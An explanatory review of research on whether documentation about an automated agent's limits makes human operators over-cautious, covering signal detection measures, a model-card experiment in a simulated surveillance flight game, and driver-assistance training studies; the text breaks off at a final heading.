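# Why telling operators about an AI's limits can make them too cautious, and what may prevent it

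## What does it mean for an operator to be too cautious about an AI?

In research on people who work with automated systems, excess caution means more caution than the probabilities and consequences in a task justify. For example, a driver may switch off a lane-keeping system on a road where it works well. A drone pilot may fly a stretch by hand that the autopilot would have flown better, or may never try a useful operating mode. An operator, like this driver or pilot, works with or supervises an AI system and can direct, override or ignore it. An agent is an AI system that acts in the task itself as the operator's automated partner.

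Researchers use the term familiarisation for the ways operators learn about an agent. Some operators read documentation on how the system works and what its strengths and limits are. One common form is the model card, a short standard document that describes a machine-learning model, its intended use and its limits. Others take lessons, such as those that teach drivers when a partly automated car may fail. Others practise with the agent on the task itself, without real stakes (in-situ practice).

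Documents and practice sessions teach operators different things. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes information about performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A document can describe all three. In practice sessions, operators see the performance for themselves but have to infer the process. Someone who has only read that an agent misjudges crowded scenes may have little idea how often this matters.

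### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its advice. They connect the two using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as circumstances allow. A reader who learns of a limitation from documentation changes a belief about the system. That may lower their trust, which may in turn weaken their intention to use the system.

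Any step in the sequence can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust the automation but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect the decision. So if people who read a document take manual control more often than people who didn't, the experimenter has measured a change in reliance, and would need to measure trust separately to find out whether it also fell.

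Questionnaires have the opposite weakness. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated a system of their own choosing. People who believed that their trust matched the system's performance also reported relying on it more. Because every answer was a self-report, Rehman does not claim that the reliance was appropriate. A researcher would need to know how well each system performed to establish that.

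Lee and See distinguish three aspects of how well a person's trust fits a system. "Calibration" is the match between trust and the system's capabilities. "Resolution" is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. "Specificity" is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or mode, or follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Ideally, a reader who learns that an agent sees poorly in fog will trust it less in fog and as much as before in clear weather. If the reader trusts it less in all weather, their trust is no more specific than before, and its calibration in clear weather may have become worse.

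### Relying too little and relying too much

The standard terms for errors of reliance date from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley distinguished "disuse", the neglect or underuse of automation, from "misuse", meaning over-reliance. Many researchers now use the terms under-reliance and over-reliance. An operator under-relies on a system by not using it where it would have given a better result, and over-relies on it by using it where it fails and the operator should have stepped in.

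Lee and See give examples of both too little and too much reliance on automation. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefit. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also warn that "engaged or disengaged" is a simplification, because many systems have several modes and an operator can rely on one and avoid another.

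To call a choice under-reliance, one has to compare the system with the person who would otherwise do the work. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, made this comparison explicit. They write P_auto for the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, P_man for the probability that the user succeeds by hand, and P_trust for the user's own estimate of P_auto. A user under-trusts the agent when two conditions hold together:

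- the user's estimate of the agent is lower than the user's estimate of their own ability;
- the agent is in fact the better of the two (P_man < P_auto).

Over-trust is the reverse. In their drone simulator, participants either inspected road images for potholes themselves or left the inspection to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. The researchers designed the images so that people working by hand would succeed more than 75% of the time on average. A typical participant would therefore be relying on the drone too little if they inspected by hand in good weather, and too much if they left the job to it in bad weather.

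Okamura and Yamada infer what users think from what they choose. This is practical but imprecise, since operators sometimes decline to use a system for reasons unrelated to trust. Their definition also counts only successes, so it ignores the possibility that one kind of failure is far worse than another.

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, noted that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found both errors in a single task. Eighty students sorted intact from faulty products with the help of an automated cue, which was right 90% of the time for half of them and 70% of the time for the other half. The researchers had set the difficulty so that an unaided person's accuracy would fall between the two. Participants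 used the better aid too little, and they also used the worse one, which they should have ignored.

Findings differ on whether operators more often rely on automated systems too little or too much. Wiczorek and Meyer report that most studies of alarm systems find disuse. Rehman cites recent experiments in which users frequently followed AI advice even when it contradicted other information or their own judgement. The task and the type of system probably explain much of the difference.

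Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed skilled people relying both too little and too much on agents built on language models of 2024 and 2025. In their quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 agents. When teams chose an answer after seeing an agent's suggestion, under-reliance (3.9% of the opportunities to benefit) was more frequent than over-reliance (1.7%). Teams could also mute an agent to stop it from answering on its own initiative, and 73% of muting decisions came too late. Premature muting was rarer but missed the right moment by more, almost ten questions on average in rounds of twenty. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting, while the ninth muted too aggressively and lost points that its agents would have won. Most of these teams would have done better by becoming more cautious about the agents' unprompted answers sooner, so reducing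 caution is not a goal in itself.

### Two senses of "risk-averse"

Authors who describe an operator as risk-averse may mean either of two things.

In economics, a risk-averse person prefers steady results to variable ones. Suppose one strategy earns 100 points in every round, and another earns 40 or 160 with equal probability. Both average 100, so choosing the steady strategy doesn't lower a person's average score, and it is sensible if a very bad round would have serious consequences. The preference lowers the average only when the variable strategy has the higher one. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk-averse" mainly in this sense, to describe a safe plan that readers of an agent's documentation favoured in a simulated aircraft search. Their average scores were close to those of other participants and had a somewhat smaller spread, although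 the difference in spread was not statistically significant.

In studies of supervision, "cautious" may describe an operator who tends to intervene, or to leave the system unused, whatever the situation. This tendency doesn't necessarily make results more consistent. A pilot who takes over from a reliable autopilot at every doubtful moment replaces its consistent flying with their own, and may well get more variable results. An operator can also choose a low-variance plan that gives the agent a lot to do.

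*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. The commuter can err by driving on a day that stays dry or by cycling on a day when it rains. The choice depends on how good or bad each outcome would be and on how well the look of the sky distinguishes wet days from dry ones. An operator who watches an agent is in much the same position.

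### Measuring discernment and leaning separately

Signal detection theory separates how well an operator can tell which cases need intervention from how readily the operator steps in. Stepping in when a case needs it is a hit, and failing to do so is a miss. Stepping in when the agent would have handled the case alone is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of cases needing intervention in which the operator steps in. The false-alarm rate F is the share of all other cases in which the operator steps in.

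The theory supposes that each case gives the operator some impression of how badly things are going. Cases that need intervention look worse on average, but the two groups overlap. The operator steps in whenever the impression passes a certain threshold, the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for the two quantities of interest:

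- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions produced by the two kinds of case. If d′ is 0, the operator cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. The criterion (c) is how far the operator's threshold is from the neutral point midway between the two averages. The operator leans towards intervening when c is negative and towards holding back when c is positive.

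In an invented example, an operator has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25 before reading about an agent's limits, which gives a d′ of about 1.35 and a c of 0. After reading, the hit rate rises to 0.90, but the false-alarm rate rises too, to 0.47. Sensitivity (d′) is almost unchanged at about 1.36, while c falls to about −0.60. The operator now steps in more often both when it is needed and when it isn't, and is no better at telling the two apart. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would wrongly conclude that the operator had learned to recognise the agent's failures.

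Words can have this effect in other fields. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also stress that the remedy depends on whether the criterion or sensitivity has changed. Factory inspectors, for example, find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed, and a remedy for that would not restore lost sensitivity.

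Such figures can be misread in three ways. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning. Psychologists also call a high threshold "conservative", so a conservative operator here is one who seldom intervenes, contrary to everyday usage. Finally, the measures fully separate leaning from sensitivity only if the two sets of impressions follow normal distributions of equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect. If it fails, a change in leaning alone can look like a change in sensitivity.

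If an operator never lets the agent act, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 1. z has no finite value at 1, so d′ cannot be calculated, and most researchers set it to 0 by convention. A reader could take that 0 to mean that the operator cannot tell the two kinds of case apart, when the operator's choices don't show whether they can. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. d′ can then be calculated, but it still doesn't show whether the operator can tell the cases apart.

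### When is caution excessive?

A criterion of −0.60 is more cautious than a criterion of 0. Whether it is too cautious depends on how often cases need intervention and on what each error costs. Let p be the proportion of cases that need intervention. An operator who wants the lowest expected cost should step in whenever the expected cost of leaving the agent alone is greater than the expected cost of intervening. This means comparing how likely the present impression is if the case needs intervention with how likely it is if the case does not. Intervention pays when the ratio of those likelihoods is above

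β* = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov give for β and c imply that the natural logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′. Dividing by d′ therefore gives the best criterion:

c* = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′.

Suppose 5% of cases need intervention and d′ is 1.35. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, c* is about +0.48. The operator should then lean towards leaving the agent alone, so a criterion of −0.60 is too cautious. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, c* is about −1.23, and an operator with a criterion of −0.60 is not cautious enough. The table gives the consequences over 1,000 cases, of which 50 need intervention, with one false alarm as the unit.

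| | Before reading (c = 0) | After reading (c ≈ −0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 12.5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 237.5 | 446.5 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 362.5 | 496.5 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 | 1,487.5 | 946.5 |

At the best criterion, the totals would be about 329 and 817. Reading the document prevents 7.5 misses and adds 209 false alarms, so in this example it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 28 times as bad as a false alarm. Even then, reading it lowers the share of the operator's interventions that are necessary from about 14% to about 9%.

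Designers of alarm systems face the same trade-off. Wiczorek and Meyer describe a "fail-safe" approach, in which engineers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most of the resulting alarms are false, so operators trust the system less and respond to it more slowly or less often. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and in particular to designers who overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. The term (1 − p)/p represents that rarity. When p is 0.05, the term equals 19, so a miss must be 19 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify even a neutral criterion.

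Whether an operator counts as too cautious also depends on how a researcher measures performance. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* derives separate best criteria for accuracy, for reward, and for the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. On the figures used here, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is greatest at c = 0. Accuracy, which counts both errors equally, is greatest at about +2.18, where the operator would step in for only about 7 of every 100 cases that need it. Judged by accuracy, almost any attentive supervisor is too cautious. In a laboratory game, the scoring rules set the penalty for each error. For drivers or clinicians, somebody has to estimate how bad each error is, and observers who weigh a miss differently can disagree about whether the same operator is too cautious.

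## What did the experiment behind the claim find?

The claim that documentation can make operators too cautious about an agent comes mainly from one experiment, which Bowers and colleagues ran at the Georgia Institute of Technology and released in May 2025. They report that people who read a document about their AI partner adopted effective team strategies sooner than others, but that reading it also "biased participants towards risk-averse behavior that prevented high scores". Their data on how participants behaved are stronger than their data on whether that behavior lowered scores.

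### The task and the agent

Participants played a computer game that simulates a surveillance flight. The human flies one aircraft by clicking on a map, and the agent flies another. Dots on the map represent targets, which may be neutral or hostile, and each hostile target has a weapon with a limited range. The team has four minutes to identify as many targets and weapons as it can. Both aircraft start with 10 health points and take damage if they fly within range of a weapon.

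The researchers designed the game so that a player can use either aircraft's sensors to identify every target from a safe distance, but must fly into a weapon's range to identify the weapon. This makes identifying weapons the main source of danger.

The agent follows fixed rules. It flies to the nearest target that fits two priorities: what to look for (targets only, or targets and weapons) and where to look (one quarter of the map, or all of it). The operator can put it into any of three modes at any moment:

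- **Auto**: the agent sets both priorities. It decides whether to look for weapons by a formula that combines its remaining health with the number of hostile targets nearby. It gives preference to the quarter of the map with the most unknown targets, but only if that quarter has at least seven more than the next.
- **Priorities**: the operator sets both priorities, and the agent plans its own route.
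- **Override**: the operator sends the agent to a particular point or tells it to hold its position.

The researchers made the agent's aircraft hardier than the human's to reflect the different build of a real uncrewed aircraft and to give teams a reason to divide the work. An operator who knows about the difference can look for targets and send the agent after the weapons.

### How the groups prepared

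The 60 participants were students and faculty at a university, aged 18 to 39. All played video games or had in the past, 55 of them for more than five hours a week. Before the session, they answered a questionnaire on topics including gaming, experience with AI and general trust in technology, and the researchers used the answers to balance three groups of 20.

The document group read six pages in the style of a model card. They covered how the agent plans its path and makes decisions, its strengths and weaknesses, and technical details such as what information it receives. The practice group flew a no-stakes training round with the agent. The control group learned only that the agent would help with the search and how to give it commands.

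The document and control groups also flew a training round, but without the agent. So when the document group began its first scored round, its members had read about the agent but had never seen it fly.

Everyone then played four rounds on the same four maps. The researchers paused each round three times to ask where the two aircraft were and how much health each had left. After the last round, participants filled in questionnaires on trust and workload, took a three-question quiz on how the agent would behave, and gave an interview.

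### How the scoring rewarded caution and risk

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each target identified | +10 |
| Each weapon identified | +5 |
| Each health point the human has left at the end | +70 |
| Each second left on the clock when the team finishes early | +15 |
| Loss of the human's aircraft | −400 |
| Loss of the agent's aircraft | −300 |

The scoring rules themselves give players a good reason to let the agent take the risks. A team that identifies every target earns 600 points, and a human who stays out of range of every weapon keeps all 10 health points, which are worth another 700. A cautious player who leaves the weapons to the agent can therefore expect about 1,300 points, plus 5 for each weapon the agent identifies. Damage to the agent's aircraft doesn't reduce the score unless the aircraft is lost, and losing it reduces the score only as much as losing 4.3 of the human's health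 points.

To go far beyond 1,300, a team has to finish early. It earns the time bonus only if it identifies every target and every weapon, and the agent cannot identify all the weapons by itself in four minutes. The human has to fly into range of some of them. A health point is worth 70 points and a second is worth 15, so each health point lost must save about 4.7 seconds. If T is the number of seconds left on the clock and D is the number of health points lost, the gain over the cautious plan is roughly

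15T − 70D.

The fastest team in the experiment finished with 84 seconds to spare and earned 1,260 points for it, more than a full set of health points is worth. A player this fast would therefore lose a great deal by playing safe. Finishing 20 seconds early earns only 300 points, so a player who loses five health points in the attempt ends up with a lower score than the cautious plan would give. A player whose aircraft is destroyed loses 400 points and the whole health bonus, ending up 1,100 points below the cautious plan.

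Players must decide whether to go after the weapons without knowing whether they will finish early. Suppose a player expects to lose four health points in the attempt and, if it succeeds, to finish with 30 seconds left. The attempt takes 280 points off the score whether or not it succeeds and adds 450 if it does, so it raises the score on average only if it succeeds more than 62% of the time. A player who would lose the same health but could finish 84 seconds early would need to succeed only 22% of the time. The cautious plan was therefore too cautious for skilled players but sensible for others. Bowers and colleagues report that many participants lost more points through damage than they gained by finishing early, although the best players earned both bonuses.

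### What participants did with the agent

All three groups kept the agent in Priorities mode more than 70% of the time. The rest of the time, the document group used Override more than the other groups (p = 0.031) and Auto less (p = 0.025). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and the researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant. The practice group used Auto the most, especially in the first two rounds (p = 0.014).

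Part of the practice group's preference for Auto was temporary. In the last two rounds, the document and practice groups both used Auto less and the other modes more, and the change was clearest in the practice group (p = 0.05). The control group's use of the modes stayed the same.

The groups also differed in how much of the danger they gave to the agent. Participants in the document and practice groups told the agent to identify weapons more often than the control group did (p = 0.021), and less often told it to look only for targets (p = 0.0007). In the document group, the agent made a larger share of the team's weapon identifications, a difference that was significant in the first two rounds (p = 0.0199) but not over all four (p = 0.115). The control group began to send the agent after weapons in later rounds, apparently having worked out the advantage themselves.

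The people who had read the document relied on the agent more for the dangerous part of the job but left fewer of the decisions to it. Bowers and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire after the last round but do not compare the groups' answers, so it is unclear whether those who read the document trusted the agent less in general or only trusted it less to make its own decisions.

Participants varied a great deal within the groups. Some steered the agent from point to point, while others gave it no commands in four rounds. Seven participants directed it so closely that they neglected their own aircraft, and they often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed the round.

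### Scores, understanding and effort

| | Document | Practice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average round score | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Average quiz score (out of 3) | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Correct on choosing between a near target and a distant cluster | 60.0% | 47.4% | 45.0% |
| Correct on detours to targets along the way | 80.0% | 89.5% | 75.0% |
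| Correct on a quarter of the map with six more targets | 45.0% | 47.4% | 30.0% |

The researchers had expected both kinds of preparation to raise scores, but neither clearly did. On average, the practice group scored 20 points higher than the control group, and the document group scored 12 points higher. A team earns more than 20 points by finishing a second and a half early.

With 20 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. If the standard deviations describe variation between participants, the difference between the document and practice groups has a 95% margin of error of about 130 points, so the document may have lowered or raised its readers' scores by 100 points.

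The document group's scores also varied less. The practice group's variance was more than three times as large. Yet Levene's test, which checks whether groups differ in their spread, gave a p-value of 0.184. The document may have reduced the spread, or a few extreme scores in the other groups may account for the difference.

The document group's average score fell less than the other two groups' between the second and third rounds, and it was the highest of the three in the fourth and final round. Eight members of the group told the interviewer they had needed one or two rounds before they could use what they had read. A longer experiment might have produced better results for the document.

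Participants' understanding of the agent was modest in every group, and total quiz scores did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.37). On the two-choice question about a near target and a distant cluster, only the document group did better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Fewer than half of the people who had read the document knew that a lead of six targets was too small to attract the agent to a quarter of the map. Most participants found the formulas behind Auto too complex to be useful during play.

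Experience with AI did not help people learn from the preparation. In the document and practice groups, participants with AI experience averaged 1.45 on the quiz, compared with 2.11 for those without it. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the experienced participants had expectations about rule-based systems that did not fit this agent.

The practice group reported more effort (p = 0.016) and more frustration (p = 0.027) than the others. Across participants, frustration was higher when the human identified more of the weapons than the agent did, when the team took more damage, and when it finished early. All three are features of riskier play, so the practice group's bolder style may have been more tiring as well as more variable. The groups kept track of the two aircraft about equally well.

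### Why some participants avoided Auto

In the interviews, eight members of the practice group described Auto as effective, compared with two people in the other groups. Six participants from the document and control groups said they had hesitated to use Auto because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment in a scored round.

This is the study's most direct evidence that caution kept people from trying a useful mode, but it is weak evidence about documentation. Bowers and colleagues do not report how many of the six had read the document. Any who were in the control group hesitated without having read anything about the agent's limits. Neither the document group nor the control group had practised with the agent.

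An earlier study by the same laboratory also suggests that people can dislike a mode simply because it is opaque. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, had 27 participants fly a similar mission with four versions of an automated pilot. Participants disliked the version that could reject their instructions without explaining why. They clearly preferred the version that steered around enemy weapons but left them in charge of navigation. They had tried all four versions, so their preferences drew on experience.

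Operators in the later study may also have had a practical reason to leave Auto off. In Auto, the agent decides whether to look for weapons using a formula that accounts for its own health and nearby hostile targets. An operator who wants it to keep identifying weapons has to set that priority by hand, which takes it out of Auto. Participants who understood the agent's strengths also sent it to particular quarters and points on the map to give it a more efficient route. These choices could explain the document group's lower use of Auto and higher use of Override without any distrust of the agent's judgement.

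### Did caution cost the readers points?

Bowers and colleagues attribute their results to players becoming too attached to a safe plan. Readers of the document learned that the agent could take on the dangerous work, so they gave it all of that work and kept their own aircraft safe. Players who took so little risk typically scored around 1,300, and most of them were in the document group. In the researchers' account, sticking to this plan kept many of them from the higher scores that came with finishing early.

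The account fits what participants did, but the average scores do not suggest that the cautious plan was a mistake for most of them. Participants who followed it typically scored 1,300, which is higher than the average of any of the three groups, so those who played in other ways must have averaged less than 1,300. This comparison does not isolate the value of taking risks, because some of those participants did badly for other reasons, such as trying to steer the agent at every moment.

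Caution also seems to have helped the document group avoid some very low scores. As a rough illustration, if scores in each group were normally distributed with the reported average and standard deviation, about 2% of the document group's scores would be below 1,000, compared with 12% of the practice group's. But only about 6% would be above 1,500, compared with 21% in the practice group. Which pattern is better depends on whether getting very high scores matters more than avoiding very low ones.

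In earlier work, the same laboratory had counted steadier results as a benefit. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, compared an automated pilot that left the human to avoid enemy weapons with one that avoided them itself. They scored each mission from 0 to 1 on damage and time. When the workload was high, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) was 0.163 with the first pilot and 0.057 with the second. They called the team's performance with the second pilot more predictable, and recommended that the automated pilot's level of authority depend on the sensitivity of the mission. The steadier results came with drawbacks there too. Missions took longer with the second pilot, and under high workload only 44.4% of participants passed a question on the current situation, compared with 70.3%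 with the first.

In the 2025 experiment, the top 20% of participants received a 25% bonus on their payment, which favoured variable play. If the researchers ranked people by score, a player who reliably earned 1,300 points would have had little chance of the bonus. Under the same rough assumption of normal distributions, the cut-off would be about 1,455 points, and about 12% of the document group would reach it, compared with 26% of the practice group and 22% of the control group. A participant who knew about the bonus and wanted it had good reason to gamble, even if gambling lowered the average score. Real surveillance crews would seldom face such an incentive, and for them losing an aircraft in a failed gamble would matter far more than a record time.

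It is also doubtful whether avoiding Auto was under-reliance, since that would require Auto to have given better results. Bowers and colleagues found that how much control participants kept over the agent had no significant effect on the team's score. Auto may have been better in some situations, but the published results do not identify any, and the researchers did not set up cases in which an operator should or should not have stepped in. No one can therefore calculate sensitivity (d′) or a criterion (c) from the published results.

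### Was it the list of weaknesses?

Even if the document did make its readers more cautious, its description of the agent's weaknesses may not have been the reason. The document also described strengths, and one of them seems to have influenced how readers played. In the interviews, 13 participants, nine of them from the document group, said that knowing the agent's strengths and weaknesses had been valuable. They specifically meant knowing that the agent could avoid weapon damage. This encouraged them to give it the riskiest work, whereas fear of its failures would have discouraged them from doing so.

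People may thus have settled on the first good plan they read about. Bowers and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they write of an "over-fixation" on the strategy. Someone who reads that the agent is hard to damage can work out the cautious plan before the first round, while someone without the document has to discover it and may try riskier ways of playing in the meantime. A document that listed only strengths could have had the same effect.

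All the readers in this experiment received the same six-page document, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Researchers would need to vary the document's content, for example by giving one group a version without the weaknesses and another a version without the strengths.

The document and practice groups are also hard to compare because one only read about the agent and the other only practised with it. The practice group's greater use of Auto may be an effect of practice alone. The control group is a better comparison for the effect of reading, since its members also trained without the agent. Compared with them, readers had a slightly higher average score, a smaller spread and a stronger tendency to send the agent after weapons. The researchers recommend combining the document with practice, but no group did both.

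The interviews are also inconclusive. The interviewer asked members of the document group directly about the model card, and asked the others what they had learned by watching the agent. The different questions could explain some of the differences in what people mentioned.

### Statistical strength, publication and replication

The paper contains 15 p-values, and nine of them are at or below 0.05. When researchers run many tests, some are likely to come out significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.003. The only result that would pass is that the document and practice groups were less likely to tell the agent to look just for targets (p = 0.0007). The findings on Auto and Override may still be real, but they would not pass and need confirmation from new data.

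The paper also seems to misreport the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of groups and participants, for two of the tests on Auto. It gives them as 1 and 3, but for three groups of 20 they should be 2 and 57. With the corrected values, the test results give almost exactly the p-values in the paper. The error does not affect the conclusions.

The engineering association IEEE (2025) later published the paper in the proceedings of RO-MAN, a peer-reviewed conference on communication between robots and humans, starting on page 1960. The researchers were due to present it in Eindhoven on 28 August. Its abstract in RO-MAN's *Technical Program for Thursday August 28, 2025* (2025) still includes the claim that documentation led to risk-averse behaviour and prevented high scores.

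No other team appears to have published a replication. Bowers and colleagues state that all their source code and data are publicly available, which would make one fairly easy to run. An analyst could also answer some of the open questions from the existing individual scores by comparing cautious and bold players of similar skill, counting the very low scores as well as the very high ones, and checking whether people who used Auto in a given round did better than those who avoided it.

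## Does a list of limitations make people expect failure everywhere?

The published results of the aircraft game don't show whether readers of the document doubted the agent in general or learned when to doubt it. Research on driver assistance separates the two more clearly. The best evidence comes from a survey, a video experiment and a simulator experiment by Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez of the University of Toronto. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman's 2023 doctoral thesis, describes all three in detail.

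The studies concern two systems that many new cars have. Adaptive cruise control accelerates and brakes to hold a set speed and keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Lane keeping assist steers to keep the car in its lane. Even with both on, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

Cruise control and lane keeping both have many weaknesses. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, drew up typical cases from the owners' manuals of 12 carmakers. For example, cruise control may miss a motorcycle or a stationary car, and lane keeping may fail in fog or where the lane markings have faded. Limitation-focused training teaches drivers a list of such situations. Responsibility-focused training stresses the driver's duty to watch and intervene, and shows only a few examples of failure.

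### Early experiments on first descriptions

Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied how drivers' first information about adaptive cruise control affects their trust in it. Some drivers received a correct description, some an incomplete one that left out problems, and some one that warned of too many problems. As DeGuzman recounts, drivers whose description listed more limitations trusted the system less after reading it. But drivers who already knew of a limitation seemed to lose less trust when they encountered it.

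Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) also measured behaviour. In a driving simulator, they gave some drivers an introduction meant to raise trust, which made takeovers seem rare and not critical, and gave others one that put more weight on the system's limits. Drivers who received the trust-raising introduction reported more trust and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the road. Drivers with higher trust also looked more at a side task and less at the road.

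These results favour the sterner introduction, but takeover time in an emergency does not measure excess caution. A driver who distrusts the system everywhere does just as well on that measure as one who distrusts it only where it fails. Experimenters can tell the two apart only by also testing situations that the system can handle.

Two other experiments suggest that the effect of a list depends on more than its contents, and that drivers taught about a system's limits can still be too incautious. Singer and Jenness (2020) included limitations in all their training materials but varied the tone, calling the same system "AutonoDrive" for some drivers and "DriveAssist" for others. The AutonoDrive group overestimated what the system could do and spent more time with their hands off the wheel. Victor and colleagues (2018) taught drivers about a system's limits in a classroom and reminded them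 in the car to watch the road. On a test track, 30% of the drivers still hit an inflatable car in their path, and many of them said afterwards that they had expected the system to handle it.

### What drivers believe before training

Whether a warning makes people too cautious depends partly on what they already believe about the system. In 2020 and early 2021, DeGuzman and Donmez surveyed 102 drivers who owned a car with adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, or both, and 262 who had never used either. Participants judged 51 statements about adaptive cruise control and 38 about lane keeping, and rated their confidence in each answer.

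Most people knew what the systems were for, but owners knew no more about the limits of cruise control than non-owners did, answering 47% of those questions correctly compared with 46%. Both groups tended to overrate the systems. They got 39% to 45% of questions wrong when an error meant expecting too much, but fewer than 25% when an error meant expecting too little. They were also fairly sure of their wrong answers, with average confidence between 4.5 and 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Some added caution would therefore bring many drivers' expectations closer to what the systems can do.

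The survey also suggests that a list matters most to people who have never used the system. Among non-owners, those who were better at telling real capabilities from false ones trusted the systems less. DeGuzman found no significant link among owners, although the sample of lane keeping owners was too small to rule one out. Trust was only weakly related to intended behaviour. Among non-owners, each extra point of trust went with a 0.14-point increase in stated willingness to do other things at the wheel, with both measured on five-point scales. These are correlations in self-reports, so they don't show that learning about limits lowers trust or that lower trust changes how people drive.

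### Two videos about the same systems

DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) tested the effect of a list directly in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, comparing two training videos on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). Each video lasted about eight minutes and began with a similar introduction to what the systems do and how their sensors work.

The limitation video then went through 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control may not work and 21 in which lane keeping may not, with a picture for each. The responsibility video showed two situations. In one, a slower car cut in ahead, and in the other, the lane markings disappeared and the car drifted out of its lane. Each situation was played twice, first with the driver looking at a phone and crashing, then with the driver watching the road and stepping in.

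The researchers analysed answers from 61 Canadian drivers. About half had used both systems at least five times, and the others had never used either. Over a video call, participants watched 16 clips of real dashcam footage. Half showed a visible reason to take over speed or steering, and half showed scenes the systems should be able to handle. After each clip, participants described what they would do if both systems were on, and rated their trust. They judged the same clips before the video, just after it, and at least four weeks later, and never learned whether their answers were right.

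The researchers counted taking control as a hit if the scene required it, and counted taking control or switching a system off as a false alarm if the scene did not. This let them measure sensitivity (d′) separately from the tendency to take over (c).

| Limitation video compared with responsibility video | Just after | At least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) in the clips | No significant difference | No significant difference |
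| Criterion (c) in the clips | Stronger leaning to take over (p = .007) | No significant difference |
| Criterion (c) in a knowledge questionnaire | Stronger leaning to answer that the systems would fail (p = .02) | No significant difference |

The two videos taught people about equally well to recognise the scenes that needed a takeover. Participants new to the systems improved after the training and kept the improvement, while experienced users did not change significantly.

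The two groups differed in how readily they took over. Both leaned more towards taking control after their video than before it, but the shift was larger after the limitation video. Viewers of that video had a negative average criterion, significantly lower than the other group's (t(124) = 2.74, p = .007). The t value corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is substantial given that the videos were the same length and covered the same systems. By the follow-up, the gap was no longer significant.

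The questionnaire, which asked participants where they expected the systems to work, gave similar results. Just after training, viewers of the limitation video were more inclined to answer that the systems would fail, whether or not this was true. This tendency had weakened by the follow-up. The researchers gave the questionnaire only after the videos, so they could not compare the answers with participants' earlier beliefs.

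Both videos also reduced trust, both in scenes that needed a takeover and in scenes that the systems could handle. In the scenes that the systems could handle, viewers of the limitation video trusted them less than viewers of the responsibility video did (p = .02). In Lee and See's terms, their distrust was less specific than it should have been.

Even so, they were far from expecting failure everywhere. In the scenes that the systems could handle, both groups' average trust was between 5 ("somewhat agree") and 6 ("agree") on a seven-point scale. Part of the gap in trust may also have existed before the limitation video was shown. DeGuzman reports the difference as an average over all three tests, one of which took place before anyone had seen a video, and does not report that the gap widened afterwards. The evidence that the video affected the criterion is stronger, because the difference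 between the groups on that measure depended on the stage of the study (p = .003).

### Was the extra caution excessive?

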